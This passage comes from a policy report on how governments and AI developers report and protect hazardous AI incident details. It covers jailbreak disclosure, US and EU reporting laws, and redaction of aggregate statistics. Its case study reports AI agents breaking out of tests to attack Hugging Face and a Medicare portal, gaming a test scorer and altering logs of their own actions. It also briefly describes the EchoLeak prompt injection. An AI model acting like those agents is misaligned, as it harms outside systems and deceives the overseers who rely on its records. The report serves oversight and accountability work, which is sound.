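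The NSA may also be the wrong body to see such findings first. It protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it may want to use a weakness before others repair it. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, according to *The Washington Post*. Somebody obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals, although Microsoft had already released a patch. For the same reason, a body that receives reports of jailbreaks should be run by people who have no reason to use them.

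### Too much secrecy, then too much sharing

Officials tend to classify too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that about three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. A Pentagon official told Congress in 2004 that the share might be half. These figures are impressions, but a 2006 audit offers firmer evidence. The office that oversees classification examined a sample of the roughly 25,000 records that agencies had withdrawn from public shelves at the National Archives. It judged 24% of the sampled withdrawals clearly wrong and another 12% questionable. Most of the records were old, so the audit doesn't show how often new information is wrongly classified.

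Under the 2009 order, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. But they still have an incentive to classify too much, because they are rarely criticized for it and can lose their careers for releasing too much. AI reporting bodies would face the same pressure.

Secrecy between agencies contributed to the failure to stop the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker had a U.S. visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI didn't start looking for them until late August 2001. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to reward sharing, and it recommended that each report begin with the information in its most shareable form and keep the sources and methods separate. The contractor's report could do the same by putting the model, the date and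 the area of harm on a first page that many people can read, and the prompts in a separate file.

Wider sharing then made leaks larger. The State Department had put its diplomatic cables on a network that people across the military could search. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but did too little.

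The closest parallel to a store of jailbreaks is the CIA's collection of hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, took a large part of it in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks. An internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had not separated its most sensitive tools from one another. The CIA didn't discover the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing about a year later.

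Vetting may well work for most people, since only a tiny share of the roughly four million Americans with clearances leak anything. But all three leakers had passed vetting, and the damage each did depended on how much they could copy. A reporting body would probably gain more from preventing bulk downloads and recording who opens each file than from investigating its staff's debts and relatives.

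### Would clearances suit AI incidents?

Nationality is the most obvious obstacle. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and the Fable 5 export controls showed how hard it is to separate them from their colleagues. One of Reuters' sources warned that the government might classify cryptography research by foreigners, who could then no longer read their own work.

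Foreign regulators would depend on American goodwill. Close allies have agreements for exchanging secrets, but these cover exchanges between governments and their vetted officials. A European regulator that needed a jailbreak to test a model sold in its market might have to wait for Washington's permission. The bird flu case suggests that other countries would then have less reason to share their own findings.

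Academics would find it difficult to take part because they need a sponsor to get a clearance, and clearance holders usually have to let the government review related writing before publication. A chemist whose career depends on publishing might reasonably refuse. The pool of experts would shrink to people who already work for the government or its contractors, whose independence is in question when the government is a party to the dispute.

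Vetting also takes too long. In late 2024 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, compared with 72 days between Calif's report and PHP's planned patch. The government can move faster in an emergency. In 2013 the FBI gave bank executives one-day clearances so they could join a secret video briefing on attacks against their websites. Such clearances suit a warning that people only have to hear, but don't help engineers who need to work with a jailbreak for weeks on ordinary computers.

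Clearances make the most sense where the government already holds the secret and a few vetted experts can do the work, as in the NNSA's tests. A reporting body could arrange for a few cleared specialists to judge nuclear outputs on government premises. On its form, it would ask reporters not to paste in answers about nuclear weapon design and direct them to those specialists. The contractor's chemical text could go to a vetted chemist under rules similar to those for CUI. The prompts could go to developers under an embargo, regardless of their engineers' nationality.

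## Incident reports required by law in California, New York and the European Union

Few AI incidents involve classified information, so ordinary laws on public records and trade secrets cover most of the reports governments receive. California, New York and the European Union (EU) each require developers to report certain serious incidents. These laws mostly cover events that have already caused harm, which the contractor's jailbreak has not. But if someone used it in a deadly attack, the developer would have to describe the failure to a government office. The three laws differ in how much hazardous detail that description would contain.

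### What developers must report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

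1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

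A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. As a simple test of uplift, the act exempts information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main argument about Fable 5, that other models could produce the same results, fails this test because other models don't count as sources.

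The contractor's jailbreak wouldn't qualify, since it caused no harm and the model didn't deceive its developer. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 wouldn't qualify either. It is less clear whether an attack that used the chemical text but injured only ten people would qualify, because the act doesn't specify how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised".

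Leaving out near misses keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The Frontier Model Forum prefers that near misses be shared voluntarily.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

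The report can be very brief. The form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could complete it by writing that a user got past the safeguards on a certain day, obtained expert-level help with a chemical weapon and used it in an attack. The developer wouldn't need to include any prompts, outputs or logs, and could amend the report later.

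Members of the public can use the same form. The contractor could try to file a report, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

### Who may see a California report

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request documents from state agencies. The legislature's stated reason is that the reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The exemption allows the office to refuse a request, but doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its copy in a lawsuit.

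The office or the state attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may send a report despite those risks. Once a federal agency has a copy, federal law determines whether the public can see it.

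The act doesn't list other developers or foreign governments as recipients. If the same prompts worked on a rival's model, the office would have no dedicated channel for warning that company, the same gap that led to the TWA crash.

The storage rules also differ by type of report. For reports about developers' internal use of their models, the office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". No such rule covers other incident reports, so a summary of an internal risk assessment could get better protection than an account of a real attack through a public chatbot. This may not matter much while reports are brief, but it would if a developer attached the prompts used in the attack.

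SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from warning the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection probably wouldn't help the contractor, or someone who had signed an NDA to join a jailbreak bounty.

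### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it. The act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

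The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a form with the same four items as California's, but gives the developer only 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. A developer will rarely understand the cause of a failure after three days, so its first report will probably contain little that could help an attacker.

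New York's office has more freedom than California's officials to share reports. It may send them to "other governmental entities", and it is allowed, but not required, to consider the four risks that California's officials must consider. A report remains exempt from New York's public records law after the office passes it to another agency.

If the federal government adopts an equivalent reporting rule, California and New York can let developers follow it instead of the state rule. In New York, developers would still have to send the state a copy of each report. California could accept a federal rule under which it receives no copy. There would then be fewer copies to protect, but the state might not learn about an incident until much later.

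Neither act calls for technical warning signs that other organisations could use to protect themselves. New York's separate law on cyberattacks against public bodies does. The text published by the New York State Senate mentions "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and allows officials to share them with local governments and with state and federal agencies. The RAISE Act could have used similar wording to help officials warn others about a jailbreak.

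### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the article has applied since August 2, 2026, although a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for these systems. Those requirements now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

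An incident is "serious" under the AI Act only if it has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, serious incidents involving high-risk systems must be reported within two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

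A jailbroken chatbot would more likely fall under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, describes what a report should contain. Its deadlines are similar, with an additional five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

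The code requires far more detail than the American forms do. Besides the dates, the harm and the chain of events, the developer must eventually provide a root cause analysis. This analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, such as the inputs used and any failure of the safeguards.

A developer could describe the chemical text without copying it, for instance by saying that a chemist judged the instructions workable. The inputs are harder to describe safely, because an accurate account may come close to reproducing the prompts. Developers must also keep incident records for at least five years, so the hazardous material stays in storage long after the case is over.

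The AI Act does more than the American laws to protect the information authorities receive. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. National authorities and the Commission can exchange confidential information with each other and with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. A foreign regulator could therefore receive a warning without its staff needing security clearance.

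| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Hazardous detail | Not required | Not required | Inputs used and a description of outputs |
| Storage | Need-to-know access, for reports on internal use only | Authorised staff only, for reports on internal use only | Authorities must secure data and later delete it |
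| Exchange between agencies | State and federal bodies | Any government body | EU authorities and some foreign regulators |
| Public requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials decide case by case |

The last row reflects the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission must refuse a request if release would harm public security. To protect a company's commercial interests, it may refuse only if no overriding public interest favours release.

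### Redaction before aggregation

From January 1, 2027, California's office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later. Both states' reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Redacting each report before adding it to the totals is safer than summarizing full reports. Everyone who works on a summary of full reports needs access to them, and a revealing phrase may end up in the published summary. One or two specialists could turn each report into a short record without prompts or outputs, and other staff could count the records. Removing the company's name is a separate step.

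Even a table of redacted reports can reveal too much when there are few developers. Suppose eight developers report 12 incidents in a year, and the office sorts them by month, four kinds of harm and three types of model. The full table has 144 cells, at least 132 of them empty. These are the others:

| Month | Harm | Type of model | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Chemical weapons | Voice assistant | 1 |
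| April | Cyberattack | Coding agent | 2 |
| May | Cyberattack | Coding agent | 3 |
| July | Cyberattack | Chatbot | 1 |
| August | Loss of control | Coding agent | 1 |
| September | Biological weapons | Chatbot | 1 |
| October | Loss of control | Coding agent | 2 |
| December | Chemical weapons | Chatbot | 1 |

If only one of the eight developers sells a voice assistant, the March entry identifies it. The candidates would be easy to find in New York, where the office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The entry also gives a clue to the technique, because an attacker would guess that the weakness involves speech.

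The office could drop the months and model types, and merge the two kinds of weapon:

| Harm | Incidents in the year |
|---|---|
| Weapons | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 6 |
| Loss of control | 3 |

Removing the detail hides the voice assistant, but it also hides a useful pattern. The detailed table showed five cyberattacks involving coding agents in April and May, which may mean that one technique works on several companies' products. Other developers would want to know that immediately. A separate warning could describe the cluster without naming anyone, and would reach them months before a yearly report.

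### Minimum cell sizes

Many statistical offices publish a count only if it reaches a set minimum, called a minimum cell size. Neither state's law sets one. The U.S. Medicare agency doesn't let researchers publish counts of one to ten patients. Under the same rule, the office in the example could publish only the overall total of 12.

A minimum of three incidents per cell would permit the merged table but not separate figures for chemical weapons (two incidents) and biological weapons (one). Merging those two cells hides the split between them, but leaving them blank would not if the office also published the total. A reader could subtract the six cyberattacks and three losses of control from 12 and learn that the blank cells contain three incidents between them, so one must hold one incident and the other two.

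The minimum should apply to the number of companies as well as the number of incidents. If all three losses of control happened at one developer, the table would describe a single company's problems. A developer that filed two of the three weapons reports would know that a competitor filed the third.

Someone could also push a category over the minimum by filing invented reports, as in the attack that Pustozerova and colleagues describe. California's summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so staff could prevent most such attacks by verifying each report before counting it.

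Another method is to add a small random error to every count, so that nobody can be sure whether a particular report is included. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this noise may hide rare combinations. An error of two hardly matters for a count of 500 but makes a count of three almost meaningless.

Real totals will probably be well below 12, since so few events meet the definition. If California's office receives only one report in a year, about a widely reported attack, readers will be able to identify the company however the office designs its table. The office could still avoid revealing how the attack worked, which matters more for public safety than concealing the company's identity.

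### Coded fields in place of narrative

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a reasonable number of reports. They point to VERIS, a framework that describes security incidents in this way. For jailbreaks, a form of this kind might look like this:

| Field | Possible entries | Contractor's report |
|---|---|---|
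| Area of harm | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, other | Weapons |
| Technique | Known type, new type, not assessed | Not assessed |
| Uplift | None, some, serious, not assessed | Not assessed |
| Hazardous material | None, held by developer, held by reporting body | Held by developer |
| Fix | None, partial, complete | None |

The entry for hazardous material shows an investigator that the prompts and outputs exist but doesn't reveal them. Sidhu and colleagues' template has no such field.

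Codes lose much of what makes a report useful, as Charles Billings argued about aviation. They work especially badly for new kinds of failure. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification by technology written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories solves that problem but makes it harder to compare one year with the next. A reporting body could keep a written account of each incident, with restricted access, alongside the codes and use these accounts to decide when a new category is necessary.

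### Staged reports and different versions

A developer knows little about an incident at first, so several proposals divide reporting into stages. Sidhu and colleagues recommend an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, linked by a single reference number. The initial report would cover the system, how people were using it, the type and rough extent of the harm, and suspected causes. Reporters would mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, so that readers don't mistake early guesses for facts. Wei and Heim also suggest staged reporting as a possible approach for severe incidents.

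The EU's code already has developers report incidents in stages. The initial report doesn't have to include the root-cause analysis. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

This timing makes hazardous details easier to protect. An initial report can go through an ordinary channel if it contains no prompts or outputs, which gives the authority time to set up a secure one. By the time it submits the final report, the developer may have blocked the prompts.

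Pustozerova and colleagues propose varying a report's level of detail depending on whether it is for the public, someone reproducing the failure, or a court. The public might get the coded entries, engineers the prompts, and a court the complete record under seal. Someone would have to keep the versions consistent, because correcting only one could leave the others wrong.

If the complete record stays with the developer, the developer also has to keep it long enough for an incident to be discovered. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that this period may end before anyone notices a slow-building attack. As soon as a reporting body receives the initial report, it could ask the developer to preserve the relevant logs.

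Shared formats would help authorities in different countries compare incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends common reporting fields and a clear boundary between confidential and public information. It found that only about a quarter of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

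### Do the exemptions protect the public or the companies?

Critics say the public learns too little under these laws. CalMatters reports that Californians can't obtain incident reports through records requests, that even legislators may get versions without the details a company calls trade secrets, and that the yearly summary won't reveal which models were involved. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to make up for this. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher whose group tracks openness at AI companies, found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents.

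Wei and Heim describe a worrying precedent from other industries, in which manufacturers used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects secret. They also cite research on state laws that exempted companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

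Supporters of the exemptions can reply that companies would leave out details if anyone could request the reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. Pustozerova and colleagues also expect fears about intellectual property to cause under-reporting.

The physicians in the survey were worried about lawsuits, so their answers support a different protection from the one in SB 53, which blocks only public records requests. A developer that expects to be sued still has a reason to write as little as possible. The U.S. rules for voluntary reports about critical infrastructure address this fear more directly by limiting the use of those reports in civil cases.

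The reply is also more convincing for prompts and outputs than for basic facts. California's form doesn't require hazardous details, so the exemption may mostly hide the developer's name, the date and the type of harm. Those facts are of little use to an attacker once the developer has fixed the flaw. The office could publish them then, or after a fixed period, and keep any technical attachments secret. Companies would dislike the publicity, but the large ones would still have to report or risk a fine.

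The rules for other documents offer a way to check what companies withhold. When a developer in California or New York redacts a safety document that it has to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) gives New York's version. A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would also have an outside verifier check every year whether a large developer's redactions comply with the law. The same verifier could compare incident reports with the developer's records to see whether it had left out embarrassing but harmless facts.

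## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the outside assessors who followed

An outside verifier can compare an incident report with the developer's records only if the developer grants access to them. OpenAI granted such access in the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September the Australian government learned that another OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare data portal in June. In both cases, people who needed to know found out late, and the delay seems to have had little to do with how hazardous the details were.

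### Hugging Face: the victim went public first

Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know which model the agents ran on.

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

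| Date | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to more such activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Responders investigated an outage the agents had caused, while their leaders remained unaware of the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems |
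| July 16 | Hugging Face told the public |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence against its own agents, and it told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

The early warnings didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests, though nothing in this account suggests that anyone decided to hide the warnings. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can halt a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

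The two companies connected their investigations through details that neither would have published at the time. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server. A reporting body that received only coded entries from each company could easily have recorded one incident as two. It could avoid this mistake by keeping such identifiers in a restricted file and checking new reports against them.

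Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran a downloadable model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Any reporting body might face the same problem, so one that wants AI to help sort reports like the contractor's should have such a model ready beforehand.

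### Medicare: 84 days from breach to notice

OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. On June 18, the agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. There were three separate delays:

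- OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, after searching the records of past tests and training.
- OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on September 10.
- The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

During the first delay, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents, citing the Hugging Face case. By then, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system, but OpenAI had not yet documented the incident.

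The second delay was the easiest to avoid, since OpenAI knew whose portal it was. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on September 5 the company promised a framework for reporting such attacks, in response to an unreported breakout in the spring that had led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. OpenAI also said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide, but it did not email Services Australia until five days later.

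OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they read it about 36 hours after it arrived. The email sensibly described the flaw and its consequences in general terms and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which kept the full technical record out of an ordinary mailbox. But a short first notice works only if it reaches someone who will ask for the rest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have been safer than an email, however carefully worded.

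The public learned of the breach by September 24, when Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. Not telling the public for those two weeks is easier to defend than OpenAI's delay, because Services Australia had to confirm the flaw and start fixing it, and an early announcement could have drawn attackers to the portal. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

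### What a public summary loses

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, offers a way to judge what outsiders could learn from such disclosures. It groups the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds: how the developer built the system, including its training; the system's circumstances, such as an unclear task or a tool with too many permissions; and the agent's own errors in noticing, interpreting, deciding or acting.

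An investigator needs three kinds of material to tell these apart. Activity logs record the agent's instructions, what it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with times. System documentation and access show the exact version and recent changes and, in serious cases, let the investigator run the system again. Tool information covers what each tool let the agent do, what permissions it required and what errors occurred.

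The table compares the public AI Incident Database's short summary of the Medicare breach with OpenAI's much longer account of the Hugging Face attack.

| What an investigator needs | Database summary, Medicare | OpenAI's account, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The general task | The name of the test, but not the prompt |
| Reasoning and actions | A one-sentence outline | A dated narrative with short excerpts |
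| Exact model | "An OpenAI AI agent" | One model named, another only described |
| Safeguards in force | Not given | The main ones that were absent |
| Tools and systems | The portal | The software involved and its flaws |

The Medicare summary omits nearly all of the logs and system details, so a reader can't tell why the agent kept going after the portal had repeatedly blocked it. It mentions that OpenAI notified the government but not when. Including the date would have been harmless, and the delay was a large part of what angered Australian officials.

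Ezell and colleagues illustrate how such gaps limit analysis using the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the sensitive material that would explain why the agent complied. Copilot may have failed to recognise the malicious instructions, or it may have recognised them and followed them anyway. A developer would probably fix these two faults differently.

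Even complete logs can't always explain a model's actions, because its written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to them. Logs may also be deleted too soon. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under a similar limit, the record of the Medicare breach could have been deleted before anyone at OpenAI looked for it.

### Did outsiders get enough to learn from?

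OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack left out many details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking for "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the open questions: how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how staff detected the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly OpenAI had warned those affected.

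Five weeks later, OpenAI's technical report answered most of these questions, including the embarrassing one about earlier incidents. The main exception was the prompt, without which outsiders can't tell whether the instructions pushed the agents towards extreme measures. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't respond when asked about the prompt. The test comes with standard prompt templates that companies may alter, so OpenAI could at least disclose whether it used one unchanged.

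Forlini also found OpenAI's report notably less technical than the one from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Hugging Face's report included lines of code and evidence from its systems. By its first announcement, the company had already closed the flaws the agents used to get in, which made publishing this detail less risky.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so earlier publication might have warned other developers and the owners of exposed systems. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, but the number of published cases doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it depends on what the company looked for, missed and chose to release.

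A list like this is most useful to other developers if each entry gives the model, the safeguards in force, how staff noticed the problem, how long they took to tell anyone affected, and what they changed. Those facts would rarely help an attacker, and naming the model is especially safe when it is internal and outsiders can't use it. Consistent model names would also help. In August, OpenAI's summary called the main model behind the Hugging Face attack "Internal Model 1", while the outside investigators called it "HPIM", so readers have to work out that these are the same model.

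### Six days inside OpenAI

Those investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI didn't pay METR but provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to help analyse the material.

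This access improved the explanation of the attack. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it. A developer that wanted only to stop agents from finding answers online would have been fixing the wrong problem. Some agents also altered parts of the record of their own actions, and METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These alterations support Pustozerova and colleagues' request for tamper-proof logs.

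OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The agreed period, June 26 to July 13, excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR also had no mandate to examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or planned to prevent another. The timeline of who at OpenAI knew what therefore comes largely from the company's own account.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR cites intellectual property as the reason for specific cuts. METR's private report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked where it had done so. OpenAI also had METR remove part of the name that one agent had given itself.

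Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell whether the missing parts would change its meaning. METR addressed this by stating at the top of its report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Other reporting bodies could do the same, since a trusted outsider can tell readers whether the redactions matter without revealing what was removed.

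METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and redaction rules don't remove the pressure this creates. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some judgments during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The reasons given for silence

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI explained the Medicare delay by saying it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its stated reason did not involve hazard, law or reputation.

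Waiting for a complete account is a poor reason not to tell a system's owner about a flaw. Somebody else could have found the same flaw in the meantime. Concern about hazardous details would have been a reason to tell Services Australia quickly and the public later, as in coordinated disclosure.

OpenAI had shown in July that it could disclose an incident faster. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and published preliminary findings the next day. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, which may explain the difference. Hugging Face had also already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had less control over when the story came out.

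State law probably didn't require an earlier report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face attack may not have met state laws' definition of a reportable incident. The most relevant category depends partly on whether a model deceived its developer, and in July the public evidence didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings a month later make deception easier to establish, but not the materially greater catastrophic risk that the definition also requires. Whether an incident is reportable can therefore depend on facts that only an investigation uncovers.

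Protecting its reputation is the hardest motive to assess because a company is unlikely to give it as a reason. Nothing in the published record proves that this motive caused either delay. OpenAI did publish some unflattering facts, such as the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

The stated reason for withholding material from METR's report was intellectual property. If developers had to record a reason for each cut, a reporting body could set a much shorter time limit on cuts marked "investigation incomplete" than on those marked "hazard". For owners of affected systems, the "investigation incomplete" cuts should expire within days.

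### Permanent assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

After its August investigation, METR called on developers to track such incidents systematically and said independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, similar to the access Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe cases.

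Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to longer-term arrangements with outside assessors. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models.

| Arrangement | Access | The company's power over reports |
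|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Six days on site, covering set dates | May redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people with employee-like access | May require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November | A scope agreed with each assessor | May redact confidential information and request delays |

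Anthropic's terms for METR look the most favourable to an assessor, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The assessors at OpenAI publish independently, and a request for delay is weaker than a right to impose one. Much depends on how broadly OpenAI defines "confidential", since a company could apply that word to almost anything it hasn't published. The word would clearly cover hazardous prompts and outputs, but it might also cover the date on which staff first noticed a problem.

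Delays should have their own rule. Assessors could routinely accept a request to wait until another company has repaired a flaw, because that wait has an obvious end point they can check. An internal investigation has no such end point, as the Medicare case showed, so assessors could agree to wait for one only up to a fixed date.

Embedded assessors also reduce the need for a central store of hazardous material. An assessor with employee-like access could read the contractor's prompts in the developer's own systems, judge whether the fix works and publish that judgment. But the developer still decides who gets access, and could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

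METR now works inside both companies, so it may be the first to notice a weakness they share. That would help only if its agreements let it warn one company about something it learned at the other.

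## One example report under each arrangement

An assessor who works inside a developer can read the contractor's prompts without anyone sending them outside the company. Under most other arrangements, someone has to send the prompts elsewhere, and the recipient varies widely.

### Who would see each part

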